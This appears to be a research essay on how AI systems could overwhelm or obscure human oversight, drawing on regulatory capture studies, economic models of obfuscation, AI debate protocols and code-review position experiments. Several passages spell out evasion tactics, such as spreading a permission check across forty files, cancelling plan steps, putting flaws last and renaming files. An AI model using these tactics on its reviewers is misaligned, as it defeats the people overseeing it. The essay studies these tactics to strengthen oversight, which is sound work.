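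The premise about favourable facts is doubtful because honest work is often long too. A new file system takes thousands of lines, and a conscientious report on a test run may list every test that passed. How much honest work has to be long before suspicion stops being a reason to refuse? Suppose again that 95% of items are good, and that every bad item arrives in a flood. If 10% of good items do so as well, the chance that a flooded item is good is

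$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05} \approx 0.66.$$

This is below the 80% she needs to accept, so she refuses. If 30% of good items are long, the chance rises to 85% and she accepts. She accepts whenever that share is above about 21%. If she refused every flood at 30%, she would lose 285 good items per thousand, worth 285, to avoid 50 bad ones that would bring a loss of 200.

Suspicion helps her even when it doesn't justify refusal. At 85% she has about three times as much to gain from finding the relevant topic as she had at 95%, so a sender needs about 117 topics, rather than 37, to make her give up sorting.

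What should worry her is length beyond what the task needs, and to notice that she has to know roughly how long honest work would be. Sixty changed files are suspicious in a fix for a spelling mistake but not in a new file system. If an AI system writes at length about everything, she can't infer anything from the length of one report. So I'd expect

 the objection to hold mainly for small, familiar tasks, and to fail for large or novel ones.

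### Regulators who have to read everything

Some readers can't refuse what they are sent. Before an American regulatory agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone and consider all of them. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that parties with enough money can gain control of a rule by sending the agency far more than they need to make their point. She calls this information capture and blames it on what the writer Clay Shirky called "filter failure". In her use, the phrase means that nothing makes participants sort and condense what they send. Appeals courts, by contrast, limit the length of briefs.

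The courts make the problem worse. A party can usually sue only over points it raised in its comments, and judges tend to disregard general complaints, so a careful lawyer raises every conceivable point in detail. Wagner stresses that this can lead to capture even if nobody is trying to manipulate the agency. The record for one workplace-safety standard included 105,000 pages of testimony and took the agency four years to process. In the shorter 2011 version of *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner quotes a federal appeals court that called a record of more than 10,000 pages "a sump".

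Some parties overload regulators with information on purpose. Wagner cites a 1978 book by Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam on how firms can use the regulatory process strategically. If a firm can't legally withhold a damaging fact, they write, its best tactic is to "bury it in a mountain of irrelevant material". This advice matches Persson's Proposition 3. A corporate lawyer told the researcher Cary Coglianese that his side built its record partly "to sort of overwhelm the agency".

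Information capture does more than bury facts. Environmental groups with little money drop out when they can't keep up with the filings, so the agency loses the people most likely to point out what matters. Detailed technical comments also carry a threat of litigation, so an agency may give way on a point it fully understands.

The best evidence comes from *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), which followed all 90 rules in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on toxic air emissions. The figures here come from a summary on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work. Before publishing a proposal, the EPA had an average of 178 contacts with outside parties per rule, with 170 times as many involving industry as public interest groups. Industry then sent 81% of the comments on the proposals, and public interest groups sent 4%. The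 EPA weakened the rule in 83% of the changes it made between proposal and final rule.

These figures show a very lopsided process, but they don't show that volume caused it. The EPA often seeks out companies because they know how their own plants work. Public interest groups would be short of money even if every filing were brief, and they put much of their effort into other work, such as obtaining the court-ordered deadlines that preceded 73% of the rules. Wagner and colleagues also discuss the possibility that the EPA proposes stricter rules than it wants because it expects pressure to weaken them. Wagner had conceded in 2010 that nobody can separate the effects of information capture from those of agencies' shrinking resources and other problems.

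Steven Croley, another legal scholar, doubts that information capture is a serious problem. He argues that agencies have many sources of information, and that when one group sends them something biased, its opponents can rebut it. Wagner replies that a right to take part is of little use to a group that lacks the resources to read the record. Much of their disagreement comes from looking at different rules. Croley studied prominent rules that public interest groups had prompted, and Wagner accepts that rules like these mostly escape capture. She is concerned about the rest of the 300 or more rules that the EPA issues each year, most of which get little attention.

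In *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Learner (2011), an environmental lawyer, accepts Wagner's diagnosis but thinks agencies and their allies can do more to defend themselves. He wants agencies to manage their proceedings as trial judges do, with orders that confine everyone to the most relevant issues. He advises parties facing a flood of filings to concentrate on a few decisive points, as experienced appellate lawyers do when they argue no more than three. These parties can also team up with companies that stand to gain from a stricter rule, such as makers of pollution-control equipment, which have the money to read the filings and a reason to point out what a competitor or customer has buried in them. Learner acknowledges that concentrating on a few points is risky, because a party that leaves an argument out of its comments may be unable to raise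 it in court later.

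## Complexity: making the thing itself harder to evaluate

Learner's advice to concentrate on a few decisive points works only when such points exist. A reviewer who gets a hundred topics can ignore the rest once she finds the one that matters, but if the item under review has forty parts that each matter a little, there is no part she can skip.

Persson distinguishes obfuscation, which makes only the description harder to process, from complexification, which makes the thing itself harder to evaluate. A bank obfuscates when it buries one monthly fee in 111 pages. A landlord complexifies when he splits the rent into charges for maintenance, utilities, parking, laundry and moving in, even if he lists every charge in plain words on a single page.

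### Two hard cases

The problem is obfuscation if an ideal editor could make the item easy to judge by rewriting only its description. Otherwise, the problem is in the item itself.

Two code changes can show the same list of forty changed files, yet one can be much harder to review. If a developer renames a function used in forty files, one sentence describes the change and a program can check that nothing else changed. But an AI agent might split a permission check across forty files, so that each file decides part of who may log in. No summary makes that change easy to judge, because the reviewer has to work out how the forty parts act together.

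The distinction between obscuring a thing and making the thing itself more complex is harder to draw for code, because the text is partly a description of what the program does and partly what the reviewer accepts. Suppose an agent gives its variables meaningless names. For someone who only wants to run the program, this is obfuscation, since the program behaves as before and a clear explanation of it would help. But a maintainer who has to edit the code for years is accepting the text itself, and the names make that text worse.

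A plan with offsetting steps raises a similar question. Suppose an agent plans to open a database to outside connections in step 3 and close it again in step 9. If only the final state matters, the editor can omit both steps and describe the net effect. But the database is exposed between those steps, and step 9 might fail. A summary of the net effect would leave out the main risk, so the reviewer has to evaluate both steps.

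### Splitting one question into many

In Persson's model, the sender can write an item's total value as the sum of any number of parts. The sender can divide an existing part into smaller ones, as the landlord does, or add parts that cancel out, such as a fee and a matching discount.

Proposition 4 applies this to a reviewer who accepts by default and can study only two parts. The sender has truthfully told her about every relevant part, so she doesn't have to search for anything. As adding parts becomes easier for the sender, it adds more, until studying two tells her too little to change her decision. She ends up no better off than if she had accepted the item unread. If she rejects by default, the sender keeps the item to at most two parts.

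In a simple example, a proposal is worth +10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Its average value is 2, so the overseer accepts it by default. If she can study it as a whole, she avoids a loss of 10 in 40% of cases, which is worth an average of 4 per proposal.

Now let the proposal consist of $m$ independent parts, each worth $+10/m$ with probability 60% and $-10/m$ otherwise. The average is still 2. The worst she can find is that both of the parts she studies are bad. They lose her $20/m$ together, while each of the other $m-2$ parts is still worth $2/m$ on average, so she expects

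$$-\frac{20}{m} + (m-2)\,\frac{2}{m} = 2 - \frac{24}{m}.$$

This is negative only if $m$ is below 12. At 12 she is indifferent, and with 13 or more parts she accepts whatever she finds.

| Parts | Expected value after two bad findings | Proposals accepted | Gain from studying two parts | Gain from studying every part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 84% | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| 8 | −1 | 84% | 0.16 | 0.58 |
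| 13 | 0.15 | 100% | 0 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 100% | 0 | 0.21 |

The last column shows how much the example depends on the parts being independent. Good and bad parts tend to balance out, so a proposal with 13 independent parts loses money only 23% of the time, and its losses are mostly small. Even a reviewer with unlimited attention would gain only 0.39 from checking it, down from 4. Most of the fall in the reviewer's gain therefore comes from the lower risk, and the rest comes from her limited attention.

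Persson requires the total to stay the same, which rules out this reduction in risk. Persson also assumes that the reader doesn't know how the parts relate to the original whole, and that she can't learn anything about the other parts from seeing one. Otherwise, if a landlord cut the rent into 13 equal charges, a tenant who knew this could work out the whole from any one of them.

Splitting a proposal into offsetting parts can hide whether it saves or loses money without reducing the amount at stake. Suppose an agent proposes moving a service to new servers, which will either save 10 a month or lose 10, with the same probabilities as before. The agent presents the proposal as three items. The first two are adjustments to other charges, each equally likely to be anything from −500 to +500. The third is the result of the move minus both adjustments, so the three items always add up to +10 or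 −10.

The reviewer learns nothing about the move from the two adjustments. If she studies one adjustment and the third item, their sum lies between −490 and 510 for a good proposal and between −510 and 490 for a bad one. She can tell which kind it is only if the sum falls outside the range the two share, which happens in 2% of cases. Otherwise she learns nothing. The sender needs three parts for this instead of 13, and a full check would still be worth 4.

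If the sender had to state the total, the receiver wouldn't have to work it out. Persson argues that no rule about communication can work if the seller can redesign the product to be hard to grasp, and that regulators may have to intervene in product design. That seems too strong for cases where someone can calculate a total in advance. For example, a law could make landlords advertise a single rent that includes every compulsory charge. The argument is more convincing for a credit card whose charges depend on how the holder uses it, or for code whose effects depend on what users do.

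Persson's real examples vary in how well they fit. In 2008 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that better disclosure alone could not solve all the problems people had with credit cards, and the banking industry strongly opposed going further. Persson also cites a Starbucks drink that counted as vegan despite containing an animal-derived colouring, because the rules didn't require the ingredients list to include incidental additives. That looks more like a gap in the disclosure rule than complexity, since customers could easily have judged the drink if the colouring had been listed. Persson describes stronger evidence from a 2016 study by Björkegren, which found that food products became more complex between 1976 and 2006 and that their design closely reflected new labelling rules.

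### When the sender sets the cost of understanding

Persson's sender makes an item harder to judge by adding parts. Linhares and Monte's *Stealth Startups, Clauses, and Add-ons* (2023) doesn't specify a method and lets the sender directly choose $\lambda$, the reader's cost per nat of information. The sender might restrict access to information, shorten the time for the decision or add irrelevant data. The reader then decides how much to learn, as in Matějka and McKay's model. The sender sets $\lambda$ for free, before it knows whether the item is good. Shuo Xu's *Persuasion through Information Cost Design* (2025) belongs to the same line of work.

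In Linhares and Monte's main example, a buyer gains 2 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one. Only 25% of products are good, and she needs a chance of at least one in three to buy, so she doesn't buy by default. The seller wants a sale whatever the quality. Their formulas give these results for 100 products:

| Cost per nat | Good products bought | Bad products bought | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
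| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The seller does best when the difficulty of learning is about 0.75. The buyer loses less from a bad purchase than from missing a good one, so when learning takes some effort, she reduces that effort by leaning towards buying. If learning gets much harder, she no longer gathers enough evidence to move her away from her default, and sales collapse. At the seller's preferred difficulty, the buyer's payoff after effort is 0.16, compared with 0.5 when learning takes no effort.

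In the 2025 version, Linhares and Monte work out when each level of difficulty pays in problems with two actions and two states:

- If the reader accepts by default, the sender makes learning as hard as possible.
- If she rejects by default and would lose less from a bad item than she would gain from a good one, the sender makes learning somewhat hard.
- If she rejects by default and has at least as much to lose as to gain, the sender makes everything clear.

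The 2023 version calls the reader in the middle case "gullible" and the 2025 version calls her "skeptical". Both names are partly justified, since she would refuse the item if she learned nothing but doesn't need much convincing.

That case can't arise for the reviewer in the earlier sections, who gains 1 from a good item and loses 4 from a bad one. A sender facing her would switch abruptly from making the item completely clear to making it as hard to evaluate as possible, at the same 80% threshold as Persson's sender. Much of AI oversight is probably like this, since the harm from a bad change often exceeds the benefit from a good one.

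A larger loss from mistakes can make the reader better off. If the buyer in the example loses 2 from a bad product instead of 1, the seller's best choice is full clarity, and the buyer's payoff rises from 0.16 to 0.5. The larger loss doesn't hurt her because she no longer buys anything bad. For the reviewer who accepts by default because 95% of items are good, the loss from a bad item would have to rise from 4 to more than 19 before the sender had a reason to be clear. Raising the loss would be risky in practice because no real sender can make a large code change effortless to understand, so some bad changes would still get through and do more damage than before.

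Setting the difficulty is also less effective than choosing the evidence. A seller who could choose the evidence, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does, could sell 75 of the 100 products in the example, while a seller who can only set the difficulty sells at most 28. Linhares and Monte prove that obfuscation never works better for the sender than Bayesian persuasion, and that it works equally well here only when the reader already accepts by default.

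With more options, how hard the sender makes them to evaluate depends on which one it wants to promote. Linhares and Monte consider a buyer who has to find the one good product among ten, some of which look more promising than others. If the seller wants her to take the most promising one, it makes learning about the products as hard as possible, because she would pick that one without learning anything, but it makes learning effortless if it wants her to take the least promising. So an AI system that presents ten designs and wants the reviewer to accept the obvious favourite has no reason to help the reviewer compare them.

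### Do people see through complexity?

The sender in these models doesn't know whether its item is good. If it did, choosing complexity should reveal that the item is bad. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) tested this in the laboratory. Senders had to report their private information truthfully but could choose how complex to make the report. They chose complex reports more than half the time, and most of these benefited the sender because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing them.

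Making the report more complex didn't change the information in it, so in Persson's terms these senders were obfuscating. The result weakens the argument that reviewers will protect themselves by treating a large volume of material as bad news. Complexity worked even though the senders knew what they were hiding and could always have sent a simple report, which are close to ideal conditions for suspicion.

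Why it worked is less clear, and the explanation changed between versions of the paper. In the first version (June 2018), Jin, Luca and Martin concluded from receivers' stated beliefs that receivers understood why senders chose complexity but overestimated their own ability to work out a complex report. In the October 2018 revision, the researchers still held that receivers knew senders were using complexity to hide bad news. The statistical analysis in the later journal version of *Complex Disclosure* suggests that receivers could have been naive about the senders' motives or overconfident.

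The two explanations have different remedies. A naive reviewer needs a warning that senders use complexity to hide bad news. An overconfident one already knows this and thinks she can cope, so a warning may do little for her. She needs evidence of how often she is wrong, which her employer could get by slipping known defects into her queue.

Complexity can also backfire on the sender. The American Accounting Association (2017) describes an experiment in which 203 people recruited online judged companies from their disclosures. Hard-to-read disclosures led them to rely more on outside information, which at least partly undid the obfuscation. Readable disclosures may instead lead investors to neglect other sources.

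A code reviewer with a good test suite could react the same way, running the tests because she can't follow the agent's explanation. An agent trying to avoid the tests might then do better with a clear and reassuring account, as Matysková's prosecutor gives the judge just enough evidence to stop her from investigating. Most professional reviewers know their material better than people recruited online know company accounts, so the experiment is only weak evidence about how reviewers would behave.

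### Needless and necessary complexity

Some tasks are complex by nature, so even a sender that does them properly will produce something hard to evaluate. An overseer therefore can't tell from complexity alone whether a sender is trying to inform or obscure. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* describes the same problem in company reports, which are roughly 80% narrative text. Some of the studies it cites find that managers add complexity to convey more detailed and precise information, while others find that they add it to keep investors from understanding.

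The most direct evidence that complexity is unnecessary is a simpler version that does the same job. An operator can ask another AI system for a shorter code change that passes the same tests. If it finds one, the extra complexity was probably unnecessary, though the longer version may handle rare cases that nobody tested. The "minimal" virtual file system that Node.js released shows that a smaller change was possible, but it presumably does less than the original proposal.

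A reviewer can also try removing parts. If an agent's plan works equally well without steps 3 and 9, the two steps were only cancelling each other out. This test won't reveal that a permission check is needlessly spread over forty files, because removing any one file breaks the check. In that case, the reviewer has to ask whether the parts could be merged.

Persson's model and Linhares and Monte's suggest a different test, because both predict that complexity depends on the reviewer's default, which doesn't affect how much complexity a task requires. An operator could give an agent the same tasks many times, telling it in half the runs that the reviewer approves unless she finds a problem and in the other half that she refuses unless convinced. If the code were more complex when the agent was told that the reviewer approves by default, the task couldn't be the reason. The test has to compare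 the code, not the agent's explanations, since even an honest agent might explain less to someone who already trusts it.

Finding no difference wouldn't clear the agent, however. It might have recognised the test, or training might have given it a habit of writing complicated code regardless of who reviews it. In the second case, the code would be needlessly complex, even though the agent wasn't exploiting anyone.

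Even if every part is necessary, the reviewer still can't study them all. Seven reviewers who took two parts each could cover the proposal with 13 independent parts, but their combined gain would be only 0.39, which may not justify their time. Dividing up the server proposal would be worse if nobody added up the numbers, because two reviewers could study all three items between them and each correctly report finding nothing wrong.

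## Arguments too long to check in debates between AI systems

A reviewer who can study only two of an item's forty parts would do much better if someone told her which two to look at. AI debate gives this job to a second AI system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two systems to argue against each other in short statements, with a person judging which gave the most true and useful information.

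In many versions of debate, the dispute narrows from round to round. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. The critic says one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The AI that wrote the code defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the critic disputes a single step, a call to a library. The coding AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The reviewer now only has to look up which version is installed.

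Debate can therefore save a lot of attention. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a person has to read when one system writes down the result of every step in a computation and the other names one step as wrong. For a million steps, she reads about 23 bits, of which 20 identify the disputed step and three give its claimed result and its two inputs. But this assumes that both systems have unlimited computing power, so the critic can always find the error.

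### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates, many about physics, in which people were both the debaters and the judges. They stopped several dishonest tactics, such as evasion and ambiguous wording, by changing the rules, but they had no fix for what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often give a long argument that both debaters know is wrong somewhere, but neither can find the wrong step with reasonable effort.

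Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is too large to factor with known methods. A fast test shows it isn't prime, without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If it could always tell which claim was false, it could find the smaller factor by halving the range about a thousand times.

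An argument with 100 steps, one of them wrong, shows what this does to a debate. Suppose that the reviewer initially thinks the argument is as likely to be sound as to contain one flaw, and that she checks steps at random:

| Steps checked | Chance of exposing the flaw | Chance that there is a flaw if she finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 47.4% |
| 50 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 90 | 90% | 9.1% |

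The honest debater can say only that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, while the dishonest debater says that every step is right. If the reviewer checks one step and sides with the debater whose estimate was closer, the dishonest debater wins 99 times out of 100.

A judge who can't check a long argument can't simply trust whoever warns of a hidden flaw, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest physics arguments, and each already had around 30 claims. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

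A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument without knowing where the flaw in it is. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely if its answer is wrong, argues that this claim supports the answer, and repeats. Barnes has since said that the recipe may not work for every proposition. Still, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists a protocol free of obfuscated arguments among the requirements for a safety case built on debate.

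### Estimating instead of refuting

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. One system, the prover, answers a question and defends the answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. After the estimator has said how likely the main claim is, each round goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
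2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
3. The protocol draws a set of answers from these probabilities and works out what they imply for the current claim. The prover gains if the earlier probability was wrong in the direction it predicted and loses if it was wrong in the other direction. The estimator gets the opposite score.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

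In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the random draw.

Take the 100-step argument again, and suppose the estimator says that exactly one step is wrong and that each is 99% likely to be right. The prover picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is right, the prover gains 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If it is wrong, the prover loses 0.99. Its average gain is

$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.$$

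The estimator expresses the same small doubt that lost the ordinary debate, but here the doubt costs it nothing because it is accurate.

A dishonest estimator could exploit this rule against a sound argument. It could say the conclusion is certainly false, insist that exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong, and give each step a 99% chance of being right. The prover knows that every step is right but can show an error of only 0.01 in the estimate for any one step. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments whose conclusions are less sensitive to single steps.

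Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability. Suppose that each subclaim's answer changes from the correct one with probability at most $\varepsilon$. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

A low $\rho$ means a robust argument. If an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, changing one step at random alters each with probability 1% but always overturns the conclusion, so $\rho = 100$. Now suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. Overturning this conclusion requires changing one sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the supportive ones, so $\rho = 4$.

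Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover earns an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer every subclaim and has a $\rho$-stable way of breaking up the problem over $d$ levels. They also prove that for any prover, some estimator holds the prover's average reward to about $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Only the first result requires stability, so without stability the protocol may reject a correct argument, but a dishonest prover still gains nothing from a false one.

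The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so individual verdicts can still be wrong. The estimator may also need a lot of computing power, because the bound on its size contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so a long argument has to be split a few pieces at a time. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but not how to build one in practice, since the construction uses the correct answers. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed it, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

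Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum, where Barnes replied. She praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the protocol excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step, and doesn't solve the examples from 2020. Irving agreed that the larger question remains open. The paper suggests that software could check formal proofs of mathematical steps, leaving debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

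Irving added that the two systems must have roughly the same knowledge. If the prover is a stronger model, it may be able to locate the flaw and keep the debate away from it. The estimator's small doubt about every step would then be a poor estimate, because the prover could pick correct steps.

### Refusing fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with a simpler rule. If the second system shows that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, the first system loses at once. Otherwise, the second system picks a subclaim at random for the next round. It doesn't have to know which subclaims are false.

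If the first system claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion when most don't, it must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers it counts as supportive. Checking one of those papers at random therefore exposes an error at least 25% of the time. If it claims that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, one error could reverse the result, so the second system can reject the argument as too fragile.

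With three levels of such claims, the chance of catching a false answer in one run is at least $1/4^3$, or 1 in 64. About 190 runs raise this to 95%, whereas checking everything in an argument with 99 papers at each level would take 970,299 judgements. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each system's best strategy whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit for cases where the only way to learn whether a step is right is to ask for a human judgement on it. For the 100-step argument, their bound implies that being right at least 95% of the time, whether or not there is a flaw, takes at least 90 judgements. Clever questioning of the system that made the argument doesn't reduce this number. This result is consistent with the 23 bits for a million steps, because the critic in that case could find the error itself.

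Using a single system instead of two opponents may not avoid the restriction. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study protocols in which one system proves its answer correct. According to Li and colleagues, one version needs a computation whose result stays the same when a small share of the human judgements are wrong, which is again a form of robustness. The other needs those judgements to follow an algebraic pattern, which seems unlikely for questions of taste or common sense.

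### What experiments have tested

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, ran what they describe as the first full training experiment with prover-estimator debate. They used small language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about long texts, with a stronger model standing in for the human judge. Training barely changed the smallest prover, and its estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the question.

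Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, rather than to the size of the models. But their experiment can't rule out size, because the models often failed to break a question into sensible parts. The failure suggests that the protocol may be hard to train. Guan and Hou didn't build any arguments with hidden flaws, however, so the result gives little evidence about whether the protocol stops obfuscation.

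Debate has done better with human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 507 people on science and technology topics they were unlikely to know. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer didn't help. Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a whole debate was no longer than about 600 words, which left little room for an argument too long to check.

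Irving said in 2025 that most experiments since Barnes and Christiano's had been too underpowered to detect the problem. There is also little evidence from practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### More time or a better assistant

In Persson's model of overload, the important fact is on the page, and a reviewer with enough time will find it. More time also helps against a short obfuscated argument. At an hour per step, she could check a 100-step argument in a few weeks. But if every claim splits into ten others over ten levels, the bottom level has ten billion claims, and checking each for one minute would take about 19,000 years. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own reasoning can be short, while the version a person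 can check may be too long even for the system to write out.

Dividing the work among more reviewers doesn't help at that scale. No one involved has enough computing power to find the flaw, however much attention the reviewer has. This differs from complexification, where a reviewer could still judge the item if she studied all its parts together.

A better assistant helps only if it can do something the sender can't, or can at least find flaws that the sender knows about. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested AI critics on programming and logic problems, with weaker AI models as judges. Critics helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. A single critique gave most of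 the benefit. But these critics could point to something specific, such as an input on which a program fails, which a critic can't do with an obfuscated argument. For RSA-2048, the reviewer would need an assistant that can factor the number.

A reviewer may do better to ask for an argument that doesn't depend on every part being correct. Suppose an agent claims that attackers can't read a database because all forty parts of a permission check are correct. If one part is wrong, checking one part at random exposes the error 2.5% of the time. Suppose instead that the system has five safeguards, any three of which are enough to keep attackers out. The claim is then false only if at least three safeguards have failed, so checking one at random exposes a failure at least 60% of the time. The reviewer still has to be able to judge a single safeguard and know that any three are enough.

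Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how many questions have robust arguments of this kind. When the agent can't offer one, the reviewer has to check nearly everything, refuse, or trust the agent's judgement without an argument she can verify.

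## Order, placement and salience

A reviewer who can't check everything usually starts at the top and stops before the end. A sender can therefore influence what the reviewer sees just by reordering the material.

### A reader who may stop at any point

Suppose a report lists twenty findings of equal length, and one of them describes a serious flaw. The reviewer always reads the first finding. After each finding she goes on to the next with probability 0.9, and otherwise she stops and decides. To reach finding $k$ she has to go on $k-1$ times, so she reaches it with probability $0.9^{k-1}$. For the last finding this is

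$$0.9^{19} \approx 0.135,$$

or about 14%. If the flaw is equally likely to be in any position, her chance of reaching it is the average over all twenty:

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} 0.9^{k-1} = \frac{1-0.9^{20}}{20 \times 0.1} \approx 0.439.$$

If 50 items in a thousand are bad and each comes with such a report, she catches all 50 when the flaw comes first, about 22 when the order is random, and about 7 when it comes last. She reads 8.8 findings per report on average in all three cases, so her employer couldn't tell them apart by how much she reads.

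| Chance of going on after each finding | Findings read on average | Reaches a flaw in a random position | Reaches a flaw in last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.9 | 25% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 44% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 12.8 | 64% | 38% |
| 0.99 | 18.2 | 91% | 83% |

Placement hardly matters if the reader almost always continues to the next finding, but it matters more in a longer report. If a report has forty findings and she has a 0.9 chance of continuing after each one, she reaches the last one less than 2% of the time.

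She could protect herself by starting at a random finding and returning to the top when she gets to the end. Every finding then has a 44% chance of being read, wherever the sender puts it. But she would no longer be certain to find a flaw that the sender puts first. If a share $h$ of senders put the flaw first and the rest put it last, reading from the top finds it with probability $h + 0.135(1-h)$. This is more than 44% if $h$ is above about 35%, so she should read from the top unless more than about 65% of senders put the flaw last.

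Real readers stop when they think they have seen enough, rather than at random, so a sender who opens with reassuring findings may also make the reviewer stop sooner. But a reviewer who knew that this sender puts flaws last would start at the end.

### Experiments on position

Code review tools such as GitHub list changed files alphabetically by default. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) analysed 219,476 proposed changes to 138 Java projects and found that later files got fewer comments, after allowing for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) reanalyses the data and estimates that comments fall by around 16% per file, at which rate the fifth file gets about half as many as the first.

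Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed defects, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed five short files. A bug in one file wrongly denied some customers a discount, and a missing "break" statement in another caused overcharging for shipping to the UK. About half of the participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the others saw those two swapped.

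| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the shipping defect is small enough to be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, so they probably paid less attention towards the end rather than stopping altogether. When asked afterwards, about three quarters said a defect's position hadn't affected whether they found it.

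Fregnan and colleagues moved the files in the list by renaming them, so the list still looked ordinary and alphabetical. A coding agent that names its own files could do the same without giving the reviewer any reason to suspect anything.

The effect on software in everyday use looks much smaller. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) studied 330,343 changes and counted a file as buggy if the next change to it included a bug fix. The share of buggy files rose only from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. Part of that rise may come from the size of the change, since only changes with at least thirty files have a thirtieth file. The measure is also crude, because the later fix may be for a bug unrelated to the earlier review. And alphabetical order scatters defects more or less by accident, so we can infer little from these data about a sender who puts them last on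 purpose.

Order can influence people by determining what they read, or by making them give more weight to what they read first. Experiments with search engines help separate the two. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, 208 people looked up political candidates on a search engine that ranked results favourable to one candidate higher. Support for that candidate shifted by 44%, in line with earlier experiments and several replications. But such rankings usually fill the first page with one side's arguments, so people who read only that page see mostly that side.

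In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) gave people with mild opinions ten search results on a debated topic, five on each side, and varied only how strongly the ranking favoured one side. The ranking made no detectable difference to how far people changed their minds. An unplanned analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the results they opened. This is consistent with readers stopping early, in which case order matters only because some of the material goes unread.

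A recent experiment on AI summaries suggests otherwise. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people rate products after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews. Their estimates imply that the summary moved ratings by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when it came after. The reviews moved ratings by about the same amount in either position. Everyone was shown both sources, so stopping early can't explain the difference. However, Wang and colleagues measured the change right after each source, which doesn't establish that final ratings depended on the order. An overseer who reads everything therefore seems less affected by order than one who stops early, but probably not immune.

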